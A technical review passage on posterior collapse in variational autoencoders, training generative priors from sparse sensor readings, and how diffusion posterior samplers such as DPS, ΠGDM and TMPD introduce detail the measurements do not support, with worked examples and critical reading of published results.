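The learned values of σ² all ended between 1.18 and 1.32, but the share of collapsed components still ranged from 23% to 74%, so the starting point strongly affected how many components collapsed. Almost half the components had collapsed in the model with the best ELBO, and the models with no collapse had by far the worst ELBOs. With 200 components to describe a digit, some collapse is probably harmless.

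### Competing explanations

Lucas and colleagues prove that, in a linear VAE, the ELBO has no local maxima that log p(x) itself lacks. Training on the exact likelihood could therefore get stuck in the same collapsed solutions. This means the ELBO's divergence term can't be the whole cause of collapse, though many researchers blame it because it pulls the encoder towards the prior.

Another explanation is that the encoder lags behind the decoder during training. The ELBO also equals log p(x) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)), where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution and p(z | x) is the exact posterior under the current decoder. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) tracked both distributions while training a VAE on synthetic sequences. At first, neither depended on the data. The decoder then began to use the code, which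 moved the exact posterior away from the prior, but the encoder's distribution did not move with it. The KL term pushed the exact posterior back toward the prior, and the model collapsed.

To test this account, He and colleagues updated the encoder many times for each decoder update early in training. On a collection of Yahoo texts, an ordinary VAE had 0 of 32 code components active, and the modified training raised this to 8. The average loss per text fell from 329.0 to 328.2 nats, but a plain language model with no code scored 328.0, so avoiding collapse did not produce a better model of these texts. On Yelp reviews, the VAE with modified training did better than the plain language model, scoring 356.9 nats against 358.1.

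However, a plain language model with no latent code scored 328.0 nats, so avoiding collapse did not produce a better model of the text on this collection. It did on Yelp reviews, where the model that avoided collapse scored 356.9 nats and the plain language model scored 358.1.

Flexible decoders make collapse more likely. An autoregressive decoder predicts each word or pixel from the preceding ones, and may do this so well that the code adds little. *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) compares two VAEs with such a decoder, both trained on small photographs. Their losses were nearly identical, at 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, but 378 of 512 code components had collapsed in one and none in the other. Neighboring values in a physical field also predict each other well, so the same risk probably applies there. But collapse doesn't require a flexible decoder, since it also occurs with linear ones.

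Wang and colleagues cover all these cases by proving that collapse occurs exactly when the likelihood doesn't depend on the code. They illustrate this with data from two separate clusters and a model whose code is a cluster label. In one best-fitting solution, each label stands for one cluster, while in another, both labels stand for the whole data set and so carry no information. Both solutions give the data the same likelihood, so even exact inference and perfect optimisation don't favour the useful one.

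This result describes collapse of the exact posterior. *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) points out that a collapsed exact posterior implies a collapsed encoder, but the encoder can also collapse when the exact posterior has not. The explanations are therefore compatible. Non-identifiability characterises the collapsed solution, while encoder lag, flexible decoders and a large σ² are ways for training to reach it.

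Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, connects collapse to the older statistical problem that a finite number of observed variables can't fully determine the hidden factors behind them. The uncertainty shrinks toward zero as the number of variables grows. If a factor has variance 1 and each sensor records it with noise of variance 4, the remaining variance is 0.80 with one sensor and 0.04 with 100. The uncertainty with one sensor is mostly what this report calls reversion to the prior, which better training can't fix.

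### Work from 2025 and 2026

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the linear threshold to deep networks in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*. They derive that the whole code collapses when σ² exceeds the largest λ in the data. In a β-VAE, which multiplies the divergence by a constant β, the condition becomes βσ² > λ. The predicted thresholds were 1 for synthetic Gaussian data, σ² = 23.78 for photographs shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, and β = 22.15 for clothing images. The divergence fell to zero near each predicted value. Components also seemed to drop out one at a time, as in the linear model.

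Their proof assumes Gaussian data and considers only small changes to the collapsed solution, and these limits matter for rare events. Suppose a storm adds 10 to some pattern on one day in 1,000, the pattern is otherwise zero, and σ² = 1. The pattern's variance is about 0.1, so the criterion predicts collapse. But a code that flagged the storm would improve the reconstruction term by 50 nats that day while adding less than 20 nats of divergence, and it would barely worsen the objective on other days. Training that starts near the collapsed solution may never find this better one.

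*Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) defines collapse locally, with a threshold that varies between inputs because some need more information than others. It adds a *latent reconstruction loss*, which decodes a code, re-encodes the output and penalises any difference from the original code. This discourages the decoder from producing the same image from different codes, because the encoder couldn't then recover them all. On handwritten characters from many alphabets (Omniglot), the share of active components rose from 6% to 86%, and the estimated information in the code rose from 2.11 to 3.32 nats. On clothing images, the share rose from 13% to 41%, but the estimated information did not increase. One possible reason is that the loss uses the decoder's noise-free output, so a component can become active even if its effect on the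 image is far smaller than the noise.

Demisse instead reduces the random noise added to the code, but calculates the divergence as if the noise were unchanged. This raised the number of active components from 14 to 29 out of 30 on MNIST, and from 339 to 512 out of 512 on small color photographs. The reported MNIST loss fell from 97.2 to 78.4 nats, but that comparison may be misleading. At the setting used, the decoder receives noise of variance about 0.01, while the divergence for a typical component is calculated with a variance of 0.16, which makes it 1.3 nats too low. Over 30 components the shortfall is about 39 nats, so if the test scores use the training divergence, it could account for the whole improvement.

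All these experiments used images, text or synthetic data, so the percentages may not carry over to sensor readings or physical fields. The threshold rule is easier to apply because it needs only the variance of each pattern and the noise level.

### Diagnostics and remedies

The simplest diagnostic is the divergence of each code component, but a large divergence doesn't prove that the code is informative. Averaged over the data, it has two parts:

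E[KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))] = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(x; z) is the mutual information between field x and code z, and q(z) is the distribution of codes over all fields. An encoder that returned a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1 for every field would have a divergence of 2 nats from a standard normal prior but zero mutual information. Estimating mutual information directly avoids mistaking this divergence for information, but common estimates from N examples can't exceed ln N, so they may level off while the true value keeps rising.

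A component is an *active unit* if its average code varies across inputs with a variance above a small threshold, usually 0.01. Counting active units can also mislead. In *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023) trained linear VAEs with five components under settings that left only two informative directions. Three components collapsed when the encoder learned its noise variance, but none did when the variance was fixed. If the fixed noise is equal across components, the code can rotate freely and spread the two directions over all five.

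The standard remedies each have a cost:

| Remedy | What it does | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| KL annealing | Raises the weight of the divergence from near 0 to 1 during training | Collapse often returns at full weight |
| β below 1 | Keeps the weight low throughout | With β = 0.2, the Yahoo loss rose from 329.0 to 332.2 nats |
| Free bits | Ignores the divergence below a set level | Can make training unstable |
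| Extra encoder updates | Helps the encoder keep up with the decoder | Training takes 2.2 to 3.7 times as long |
| Injective decoder | Ensures that different codes give different outputs | Restricts the architecture, and codes can stray far from the prior |
| Less code noise | Lets more information reach the decoder | Strong settings worsen samples drawn from the prior |

*A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) addresses encoder lag by normalising the encoder's outputs across each batch, which adds almost no training time. Lowering β has the same effect on the threshold as lowering σ². In the five-pattern example, β = 0.25 with σ² = 1 would recover both lost patterns. An injective decoder rules out only exact collapse, since a decoder with a weight of 0.01 is injective but still carries almost no information.

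### When a model ignores its measurements

A conditional VAE gives the readings y to both the encoder and the decoder, so it can ignore either the code or the readings. Dang and colleagues show that, in the linear case, the threshold applies to the variance that remains after the best linear prediction from y. The better the readings predict the field, the more of the code collapses. In their experiments on completing digits from one quadrant, collapse was likewise greatest for 1s, which had the least remaining variance, and smallest for 7s.

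Some of this collapse is justified, because good readings leave less for the code to add, but it can also make samples too similar. In the two-value field with ρ = 0.9, the largest variance remaining in any direction after the reading is 0.47. If σ² = 0.5, which is larger, the whole code collapses and the decoder returns x₂ = 0.72y every time, although the correct variance of x₂ given y is 0.352. Adding the decoder noise would restore some spread, but that noise is independent at each point, so it would not produce realistic structure.

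Ignoring the readings is the more serious failure for reconstruction. The encoder receives the complete field during training, so the code could supply everything the decoder needs. The complete field is not available during reconstruction, so the code comes from the prior instead. A decoder that had learned to rely on the code alone would return samples unrelated to the readings.

The divergence term discourages this because it penalizes information in the code but not in the readings. At the optimum of the linear model, the decoder uses the readings fully. For x₂, this lowers the penalty by ½ ln(1/0.352) = 0.52 nats when ρ = 0.9, but by only 0.004 nats when ρ = 0.1, so learning weak links between readings and fine detail improves the objective very little. Lowering β to 0.1 cuts the larger reduction to 0.05 nats, so a remedy for an ignored code can make it easier for the decoder to ignore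 the readings. Conditional networks without a code can fail too. Olischläger and colleagues describe a mechanism in which one part of the network learns early on to ignore an uninformative summary.

Swapping the readings between fields can reveal this failure even when a calibration test misses it. With ρ = 0.9, a wrong reading lowers the average log-probability of the true x₂ by 1.84 nats under the exact posterior, but by zero under a model that ignores its readings. With ρ = 0.1, the drop is only 0.008 nats even under the exact posterior, so the test works only where the readings are informative.

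## Can a model learn fine detail if it never sees a complete field?

A generative prior normally learns from thousands of complete fields. Instruments rarely record these, so researchers usually take them from simulations. In *DiffusionPDE*, for example, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 complete pairs of simulated fields, then used it to reconstruct such fields from about 3% of their points. A prior learned this way is only as good as the simulations, and some systems have no trustworthy simulation. The alternative is to train on the incomplete readings themselves, from which a model can learn only some kinds of fine detail.

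### Scoring a model only at the sensors

Suppose each training example consists of readings at scattered points. The obvious approach is to give a network those readings, ask it for a complete field, and score the result at the observed points, since nobody knows the truth elsewhere. Abdul Majid, Daras and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Physics*, write this score for a pair of linked fields, such as the permeability of rock and the pressure of the water flowing through it:

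loss = ‖A_a a − A_a â‖ + ‖A_u u − A_u û‖

Here a and u are the true fields, â and û are the network's outputs, and A_a and A_u are masks that keep only the observed points. A network can bring this loss to zero by copying its inputs to its outputs. Its values at unobserved points don't affect the loss, so they can be anything. When Abdul Majid and colleagues trained a network this way, its output was accurate at the observed points and arbitrary elsewhere. Such a reconstruction fully passes a check of consistency with the measurements.

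Sparse inputs can also cause something closer to posterior collapse. Huang and colleagues trained DeepONet, a network that maps one function to another, on 500 random points per example. Its outputs were nearly the same for every input, as if it had learned a single solution tolerable for all cases.

### Hiding some of the readings

The main remedy is to hide some readings from the network and score it on them anyway. One training step goes as follows:

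1. Take an example with readings at the points in mask A.
2. Hide a random subset of those readings, which leaves a smaller mask B̃.
3. Give the network the visible readings and their positions, and ask for the complete field.
4. Score the result at every point in A, including the hidden ones.

Copying now fails at the hidden points. The network can't tell a hidden point from one that nobody measured, so it has to predict both. Under a squared-error score, the best prediction at a point is its average value given the visible readings. A network trained on complete fields would learn the same prediction.

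This equivalence holds only if every point has some chance of being a hidden reading and the choice of points to measure does not depend on the field. If wind sensors tend to break in storms, for example, the hidden readings will come mostly from calm days and the model will predict winds that are too weak.

The idea of learning from incomplete examples predates this method. In AmbientGAN (2018), Ashish Bora, Eric Price and Alexandros Dimakis trained a generator to produce complete images and passed each one through a simulated instrument. The discriminator compared the simulated readings with real ones, so it never needed a complete real image. Ambient Diffusion (2023), by Giannis Daras and others, extended the idea to diffusion models by hiding pixels beyond those already missing. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Diffusion Model from Noisy Measurement using Principled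 Expectation-Maximization Method* that Ambient Diffusion works well for missing pixels but struggles with measurement noise.

Ambient Physics applies the same idea to pairs of fields governed by four equations: Darcy flow (fluid in a porous medium), Helmholtz (waves), Navier–Stokes (fluid motion) and Poisson (steady diffusion). Each field has 128 × 128 points, of which the training data contain a random 3%, or about 490. The method hides a third of these, so the network sees 2%. The main version uses flow matching, which mixes the visible readings with random noise ε at a time t between 0 and 1:

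a_t = t · (B̃_a a) + (1 − t) · ε

The same formula applies to u. The network receives the visible part of this mixture along with the visible readings, the masks and t, and predicts both complete fields.

Hiding very few points is enough. When Abdul Majid and colleagues varied the number of hidden points from 0 to 256, hiding the first point cut the error about 10-fold for the coefficients (the fields a) and about 100-fold for the solutions (the fields u), which they call a "one-point transition". Hiding more points helped further, up to 128. Even one hidden point per example adds up over training, because the main model passed over its 50,000 examples 25 times. If the hidden point is chosen afresh each time, each grid point is hidden about 76 times on average.

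The method also reconstructed Darcy flow from structured readings that covered 20% of the field in random patches, 40% in columns, or 75% in a single window. Hiding points worked best when they had the same pattern as the missing ones. With a different pattern, the method typically needed to hide more.

Readings on a regular grid are harder to learn from because the network can detect the pattern. To learn 128 × 128 fields from 64 × 64 readings, the researchers placed the readings on a lattice within the finer grid and hid most of them at random. The error for Poisson solutions was 37.2% with 3% of the fine grid visible, 3.65% with 2%, and 1.47% with 1%. Hiding more readings helped because the network could no longer infer the lattice from the visible points, so it couldn't fit only the points that would be scored.

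### What the 62.51% improvement compares

Abdul Majid and colleagues report an average error 62.51% lower than that of FunDPS, the best earlier diffusion method, using 4 network evaluations per reconstruction instead of 500. However, their Ambient Physics model had readings from both fields, while FunDPS had to reconstruct one field from 3% of the other. The FunDPS figures come from *Guided Diffusion Sampling on Function Spaces with Applications to PDEs* (Yao, Mammadov and colleagues, 2025).

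The same paper contains a fairer comparison. Ambient UNet, an ordinary prediction network trained without complete fields, also had to predict each field from 3% of the other. Its errors were 24% lower than FunDPS's (46% for coefficients and 2% for solutions), averaged in the same way as the 62.51%. For readings from both fields, the closest match is DiffusionPDE, which Huang and colleagues also tested with 500 points in each field. The table gives percentage errors for the coefficient, then the solution.

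| Equation | FunDPS, one field observed | Ambient UNet, one field observed | DiffusionPDE, both observed | Ambient Physics, both observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | 5.18 / 2.49 | 2.21 / 2.57 | 3.4 / 1.7 | 2.07 / 0.74 |
| Helmholtz | 17.16 / 2.13 | 7.97 / 1.99 | 9.4 / 0.6 | 7.67 / 0.44 |
| Navier–Stokes | 8.48 / 3.32 | 7.35 / 3.36 | 4.9 / 0.6 | 6.38 / 0.96 |
| Poisson | 20.47 / 1.99 | 8.32 / 1.87 | 10.3 / 0.3 | 7.81 / 0.45 |

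DiffusionPDE's accuracy came partly from a term that penalises violations of the governing equation. Without that term, its solution errors were 4.8% to 9.3%. Small differences in its column mean little, because Yao and colleagues got different errors when they reran the method with one field observed (for example, 6.07% instead of 2.5% for Darcy solutions). Still, a model that never saw a complete field did about as well as models trained on 50,000 of them.

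Ambient Physics describes its method as drawing samples from the posterior, but this is doubtful. The network receives the noisy mixture only at the visible points, where it already has the exact readings, so the noise gives it no information about the rest of the field. A well-trained network should therefore return the same central estimate for a given set of visible readings, whatever noise it starts from. The reported errors fit this explanation. For Helmholtz coefficients, the error was 7.73% after one evaluation, which can only give a central estimate, and 7.67% after 4 or 16. By the √2 rule from earlier, exact posterior samples would have an error of roughly 11%.

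This gives Ambient Physics an advantage in the comparison, because FunDPS and DiffusionPDE aim to draw samples. It also explains why so few evaluations are enough. The drawback is that repeated runs will look far too similar. Hiding a different third of the readings each time adds some variation, but this variation measures how much the answer depends on those readings rather than how uncertain the field is.

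The test fields also contain little fine detail. Huang and colleagues generated the Poisson and Helmholtz coefficients from a random process in which halving the wavelength of a short wave cuts its variance about 16-fold. A central estimate can omit the shortest waves and still have a low error on fields like these.

### Expectation maximisation

A model needs the whole distribution of fields, not just averages, to generate realistic detail. *Expectation maximisation* (EM), a statistical method from the 1970s, can learn it from incomplete data. Rozet, Lanusse and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diffusion Priors from Observations by Expectation Maximization*, adapted it to diffusion models:

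1. Start with a simple prior, such as a Gaussian fitted to the readings.
2. For each set of readings, sample a complete field from the posterior under the current prior.
3. Train a new prior on all the completed fields.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

A single measured value shows why this can work. Suppose its true variance is 1, the sensor noise has variance 0.25, and the initial prior wrongly assumes a variance of 4. The readings then have variance 1.25. Under a prior with variance v, the posterior mean is v/(v + 0.25) times the reading, and the posterior variance is 0.25v/(v + 0.25). The completed values therefore have variance

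1.25 · (v/(v + 0.25))² + 0.25v/(v + 0.25)

which becomes the new v. Starting from 4, the sequence is 1.34, 1.10, 1.03, 1.01, and it converges to the true value of 1.

Rozet and colleagues tested the method on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after deleting pixels at random. They measured the results with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when a set of generated images is more like a set of real ones. After 32 rounds, the FID was 5.88 with 25% of pixels missing, 6.76 with 50% and 13.18 with 75%. Ambient Diffusion scored 11.70 with only 20% missing and 28.88 with 60%.

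They also trained a prior on 24,853 knee MRI slices, each with only about a sixth of its frequencies. The prior produced plausible scans from as little as 1/32 of the frequencies, but the researchers did not report how accurate those scans were.

*DiffEM* (Hosseintabar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the prior inside the loop with a conditional model. In each round, the model reconstructs every example, the known forward model corrupts the reconstructions again, and the next model learns to undo that corruption. This avoids the approximations that guided sampling needs. The next table compares FIDs for reconstructions and newly generated images. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs.

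| Data and share of pixels missing | Reconstructions, Rozet and colleagues | Reconstructions, DiffEM | New images, Rozet and colleagues | New images, DiffEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 75% | 6.49 | 4.68 | 13.18 | 10.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 67.97 | 46.13 | 73.34 | 49.10 |
| CelebA, 50% | 0.61 | 0.33 | 11.44 | 10.11 |
| CelebA, 75% | 31.22 | 1.43 | 61.40 | 10.75 |

DiffEM was also faster on CIFAR-10, taking about 27 hours on four H200 processors against 47 for the earlier method. But its new CelebA images were worse on a similar distance based on a different image network, DINOv2. The distance was 345 against 186 with half the pixels missing, and 424 against 322 with three quarters missing.

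All of these scores compare whole collections, so a model could do well on them while inventing details in individual reconstructions. The sharp decline between 75% and 90% missing data is also discouraging for sensor networks, since many miss far more than 90% of the field. Physical fields are often smoother than photographs, but this helps mainly with coarse structure.

### What the readings must contain

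A prior is *identifiable* if no other prior would produce the same distribution of readings. Rozet and colleagues acknowledge that the prior is generally not identifiable. With a flexible enough model, their method arrives at a prior that is consistent with the readings but usually differs from the true one.

A model may be unable to learn fine detail if the sensors are in the same places for every training example. Suppose they are at 0, Δ, 2Δ and so on. One prior generates only smooth fields, and a second adds the wave sin(πx/Δ) to each of those fields, with amplitude +1 or −1 at random. The wave is zero at every sensor, so both priors produce the same distribution of training data. Collecting more examples doesn't help, and neither does hiding some of the readings, because the hidden ones also come from places where the wave is zero.

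Moving the sensors by Δ/2 for some of the examples would reveal the wave. More generally, every point must be observed in some examples. Ambient Diffusion assumes that the average of AᵀA has full rank, which for masks is the same requirement, because the diagonal of that matrix contains the probability of observing each point.

Covering every point is still not enough to learn how the points are related. If each example of the two-value field from earlier contains either x₁ or x₂, but never both, the data have the same distribution whether ρ is 0.9 or 0.1. Learning ρ requires examples that contain both values.

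Even observing values in pairs may not be enough to identify the prior. For example, three values that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability might be independent, or their product might always be +1. In both cases any two of the values are independent, so distinguishing the two priors requires examples that contain all three. Pairs are enough for Gaussian fields, because means and covariances determine the whole distribution, but fronts and eddies are usually not Gaussian.

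Knowing something about the field can make up for sensors that don't move. For instance, if the field's statistics are the same everywhere, two sensors provide information about every pair of points with the same separation. Regular spacing is still a problem, though, and irregular spacing would help. When sensors are Δ apart, waves of length 4Δ and 4Δ/3, each with a random phase, give identically distributed readings, so a model can't learn from those readings whether the structure is coarse or fine.

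The noise distribution must be known too. Detail so fine that it varies independently from one reading to the next looks like sensor noise. If readings have variance 0.26, the field could contribute 0.01 and the noise 0.25, or the noise could account for all of it. Even if the noise variance is known to be exactly 0.25, it takes about 12,000 independent Gaussian readings to detect the extra 0.01 at three standard errors. If the noise variance is assumed to be 0.24 but is really 0.25, the model will produce false detail with a variance of 0.01. Ambient Physics leaves noise out of its equations, while both EM methods require the noise distribution as an input.

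### Can retraining entrench invented detail?

EM trains each model on fields that the previous model partly made up, so an invented detail might become established. Hosseintabar and colleagues prove a reassuring result about the readings. Apart from training error, each round brings the model's distribution of readings closer to the true one, or at least no further away. This doesn't extend to the fields themselves without an extra assumption, which is that for some constant κ and any prior P near the true prior P*,

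KL(P* ‖ P) ≤ κ · KL(true readings ‖ readings under P)

In the fixed-sensor example no such κ exists, because the two priors differ while their readings do not.

A formula in their proof shows what happens to unmeasured detail. An exact round of EM multiplies the probability of each field x by the average of p*(y)/p_k(y) over the readings y that x would produce, where p* is the true distribution of readings and p_k is the current model's. This factor depends on x only through its readings, so two fields that always produce the same readings keep the same relative probability in every round. If the initial prior makes a storm cell between the sensors twice as likely as clear sky, the final prior will too.

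Exact EM thus preserves invented detail without amplifying it. It also can't create detail that has zero probability under the initial prior, because that probability stays zero. Rozet and colleagues warn about this and recommend a conservative initial prior for scientific work, one broad enough to include all plausible fields.

EM does correct detail that the sensors register weakly, but slowly. For a value with prior variance 1 and sensor noise of variance 0.25, each round removes 64% of a small error in the prior variance. For the stretched wave sin(0.99πx/Δ), measured by the same six sensors, each round removes only about 3%, so 36% of the error would remain after 32 rounds. A model can therefore appear to have converged while much of its fine detail still comes from the initial prior.

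Real training isn't exact, and small errors can build up where no reading corrects them. Suppose each round makes the standard deviation of every pattern 2% too small. The readings partly correct this for the well-measured value, whose standard deviation settles about 3% below the truth. For an unmeasured pattern, the error compounds, and after 32 rounds the standard deviation is 52% of its initial value. If each round instead makes it 2% too large, it grows to 188%. Sampling error in the retraining could therefore suppress plausible detail or exaggerate invented detail, and the fit to the readings would look the same.

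Experiments confirm that poor samples damage the final model. When Rozet and colleagues used cruder approximations in the sampling step, the FID with 75% of pixels missing rose from 13.18 to 39.94 with one approximation and to 118.69 with another. Bai and colleagues start from 50 clean images and retrain the model from scratch in the last one to three rounds to remove the influence of poor early samples. Retraining discards the old weights, but the first new training set still comes from the old model, and they do not report a comparison without the reset.

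The initial prior also seems to matter. Hosseintabar and colleagues ran DiffEM on CIFAR-10 starting from either a Gaussian prior or the diffusion prior of Rozet and colleagues. The reconstructions had almost the same FID (4.68 and 4.66), but the DINOv2 distance was 221 with the Gaussian prior and 187 with the diffusion prior. The diffusion-prior run also had more total training, so the initial prior may not explain the whole difference.

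The CIFAR-10 experiments with missing pixels used random masks, which leave every pixel visible in some images, so they couldn't test what happens to detail that no reading ever constrains. Running EM from two different initial priors on the same fixed-sensor data would test this directly. Any detail that appears in only one of the final models would have to come from something other than the readings.

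## How do diffusion samplers add detail that the measurements do not support?

Even a diffusion model that has learned the true prior can produce reconstructions with unsupported detail, partly because the prior fills the gaps between sensors and partly because guidance is approximate.

### Guidance and the average it needs

In the most common kind of diffusion model, adding noise turns a clean field x₀ into

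x_t = √ᾱ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise of variance 1 and ᾱ is the share of the signal variance that remains. During sampling, ᾱ rises from near 0 to 1. The network learns the *score*, ∇ log p(x_t), which is the direction in which noisy fields become more probable fastest. Following the score in small steps, with a little fresh noise at each one, produces a sample from the prior.

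The score also gives the *denoised estimate*, the average of all the clean fields that could lie behind x_t. Statisticians know this as Tweedie's formula:

x̂₀ = (x_t + (1 − ᾱ) · ∇ log p(x_t)) / √ᾱ

Sampling from the posterior requires the score of p(x_t | y) instead. Bayes' rule splits it into two terms:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The pretrained network supplies the prior score. The other term, the likelihood score, is the guidance. It is hard to calculate because the forward model gives the probability of the readings for a clean field, and x_t is noisy. One has to average over every clean field that x_t might turn into:

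p(y | x_t) = ∫ p(y | x₀) · p(x₀ | x_t) dx₀

Each draw from p(x₀ | x_t) requires running the sampler from x_t to the end. With 1,000 steps and 100 draws at each step, one reconstruction would take about 50 million network evaluations instead of 1,000. Daras and colleagues describe a large family of methods that replace this term with a closed-form approximation, and DPS is the best known.

### One step of DPS

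Hyungjin Chung and colleagues introduced DPS in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (2022). One step goes as follows:

1. Use the network to compute the denoised estimate x̂₀ from the current sample x_t.
2. Take an ordinary denoising step from x_t, as if there were no readings.
3. Apply the forward model to x̂₀ and compute the squared mismatch, ‖y − A(x̂₀)‖².
4. Compute the gradient of this mismatch with respect to x_t, by differentiating through the network.
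5. Subtract a multiple of the gradient from the result of step 2.

Step 3 is approximate because DPS treats x̂₀ as if it were certainly the clean field, even though early in sampling it is only a blurry average of many possible fields.

A single value is enough to show the effect. Let x₀ have prior variance 1, let the sensor noise have standard deviation 0.1, and consider the stage at which ᾱ = 0.5. The denoised estimate is then 0.71x_t, and the clean value still varies around it with variance 0.5. The reading differs from the estimate because of this uncertainty and because of sensor noise, so the correct likelihood variance is 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51. The correct guidance is

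0.71 · (y − x̂₀) / 0.51

DPS leaves out the 0.5 and divides by 0.01 instead of 0.51, so its guidance is 51 times as strong as it should be. This factor is about 101 at the start of sampling and falls to 2 by ᾱ = 0.99, when little uncertainty remains.

For this example, one can solve for the whole sampling run in the limit of very small steps. The table compares correct sampling with unmodified DPS, which sets the guidance strength using the actual noise variance.

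| Quantity | Correct | Unmodified DPS |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of x_t at ᾱ = 0.5 | 0.70y | 1.41y |
| Variance of x_t at ᾱ = 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| Mean of the final samples | 0.990y | 1.000y |
| Variance of the final samples | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |

The final mean is nearly right, but the samples are mildly under-dispersed, with half the variance they should have. The errors halfway through are much larger. By then, DPS already fits the reading closely, while a correct sampler still allows a wide range of values. If the reading is 2, the DPS samples are close to 2.83 at that stage, further from zero than 99.5% of the noisy values used to train the network. This does no further harm here because the score is exact, but a learned score may be unreliable where training data were rare, as Burns and Fridovich-Keil point out.

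### The step size used in practice

The usual implementation of DPS replaces 1/σ² with a constant ζ divided by the size of the mismatch, and users tune ζ for each problem. In the single-value example, the guidance then has magnitude 0.71 · 2ζ whatever the mismatch, and only its sign depends on the reading.

With ζ = 1, the guidance is about right when the mismatch is 1, 10 times too strong when it is 0.1, and a third of the correct strength when it is 3. Whether the guidance is too strong or too weak therefore depends on the sample, and no single ζ corrects it for every sample. Burns and Fridovich-Keil found that a large ζ gives the readings too much weight relative to the prior and a small one gives them too little.

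Deveney, Bogensperger and Wong (2026), in *Spanning Diffusion and Flow-based Posterior Sampling via Exact Gaussian Conditioning*, prove that the share of the mismatch DPS removes with a fixed step size doesn't shrink to zero at the end of sampling. DPS therefore ends up fitting sensor noise, which is part of any mismatch and which a sampler should leave alone. In the single-value example, a correct update removes 98% of the mismatch at ᾱ = 0.5, 50% at ᾱ = 0.99 and 9% at ᾱ = 0.999. The proof covers steps that are a fixed multiple of the squared mismatch's gradient. Dividing by the mismatch, as people usually do, should make the overfitting worse, because the share removed then grows as the mismatch shrinks.

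Fitted noise is also unsupported detail. Unlike false structure between the sensors, it appears at the sensor locations, and it makes the fit to the readings look better than it should. A mismatch with the readings well below the known noise level is a sign of fitted noise.

### Gaussian approximations

Song, Vahdat and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudoinverse-Guided Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems*, introduced a method known as ΠGDM, which restores the missing uncertainty in a simple form. Boys, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2023), in *Tweedie Moment Projected Diffusions for Inverse Problems*, went further with TMPD. When the forward model is linear and the sensor noise is Gaussian, one formula covers both of them and unmodified DPS:

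guidance = √ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ) · C · Aᵀ · (A V Aᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ · (y − A x̂₀)

C is the covariance of the clean field given x_t, and V is the value that each method uses for that covariance inside the bracket:

- DPS sets V to zero.
- ΠGDM sets V to r²I, which gives every point the same variance r² and makes all points independent. For data of variance 1, r² = 1 − ᾱ.
- TMPD sets V to C itself, which one can calculate by differentiating the denoised estimate.

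ΠGDM and TMPD both correctly use a variance of 0.51 in the single-value example, but they differ when values are correlated. In the two-value field from earlier, with ρ = 0.9 and again ᾱ = 0.5, x₂ provides information about x₁, so the remaining variance of x₁ is 0.37 instead of 0.5. TMPD uses the correct likelihood variance of 0.38, while ΠGDM still uses 0.51, so its guidance is 25% too weak.

TMPD is exact when the prior is Gaussian, and Boys and colleagues prove that its error stays small when the prior is close to Gaussian. Their error bound grows quickly as the prior departs from a Gaussian, so it guarantees little for a prior with well-separated clusters. They write that methods of this kind should be called guidance rather than posterior sampling unless they are justified further.

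They also tested all three methods on a prior with 25 Gaussian clusters, for which the true posterior is known. The score in the next table measures the distance between the samples and that posterior, so lower is better. Each range covers three levels of sensor noise.

| Unknowns and measurements | DPS | ΠGDM | TMPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 unknowns, 1 measurement | 5.1–6.9 | 1.6–3.2 | 1.5–2.7 |
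| 80 unknowns, 4 measurements | 1.0–1.7 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.3–0.9 |
| 800 unknowns, 1 measurement | 5.7–6.8 | 2.0–3.5 | 1.5–3.1 |
| 800 unknowns, 4 measurements | 0.9–1.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |

All three methods did worst with one measurement, the case closest to a sparse sensor network. In the example Boys and colleagues plotted, with 80 unknowns and one measurement, only TMPD covered every cluster of the posterior.

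The better approximation is slower to compute, because calculating C in full takes one backward pass through the network for each value in the field, or 16,384 passes per step on a 128 × 128 grid. Boys and colleagues therefore used a faster approximation for images, which made sampling only about 1.5 times slower than DPS. They designed it for filling gaps and sharpening images, and it doesn't suit more complicated forward models.

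Including the uncertainty can make reconstructions much more accurate. Deveney and colleagues compared DPS and ΠGDM on medical scans, tuning both methods and giving each the same prior and 100 steps. On MRI the two were practically equal, with PSNRs of 36.19 and 36.12 decibels. On CT scans reconstructed from 60 projection angles, DPS reached 28.79 decibels and ΠGDM 35.40, so DPS had 4.6 times the squared error. Yet DPS did better on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, scoring 0.107 against 0.154, so someone judging these scans by how natural they looked might well have preferred the less accurate method.

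### How readings affect unmeasured points

All three methods share the factor C · Aᵀ, which contains the covariances between each point of the field and the measured points, given x_t. A reading can therefore correct an unmeasured point only if the two are correlated under the denoiser. If the correlation is zero throughout sampling, the guidance at the unmeasured point is zero, and its denoised estimate doesn't depend on the noisy values at the sensors. The sampler then generates that point just as it would without any readings.

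The correlation between values at two locations usually falls with distance. Suppose it halves every 50 kilometres. At 200 kilometres from the only station, the correlation is 0.06, so a reading one standard deviation above normal raises the expected value there by 0.06 standard deviations, and more than 99% of the prior variance remains. The sample will still show fronts and eddies there as sharp as those next to the station, because the prior only contains fields that have them.

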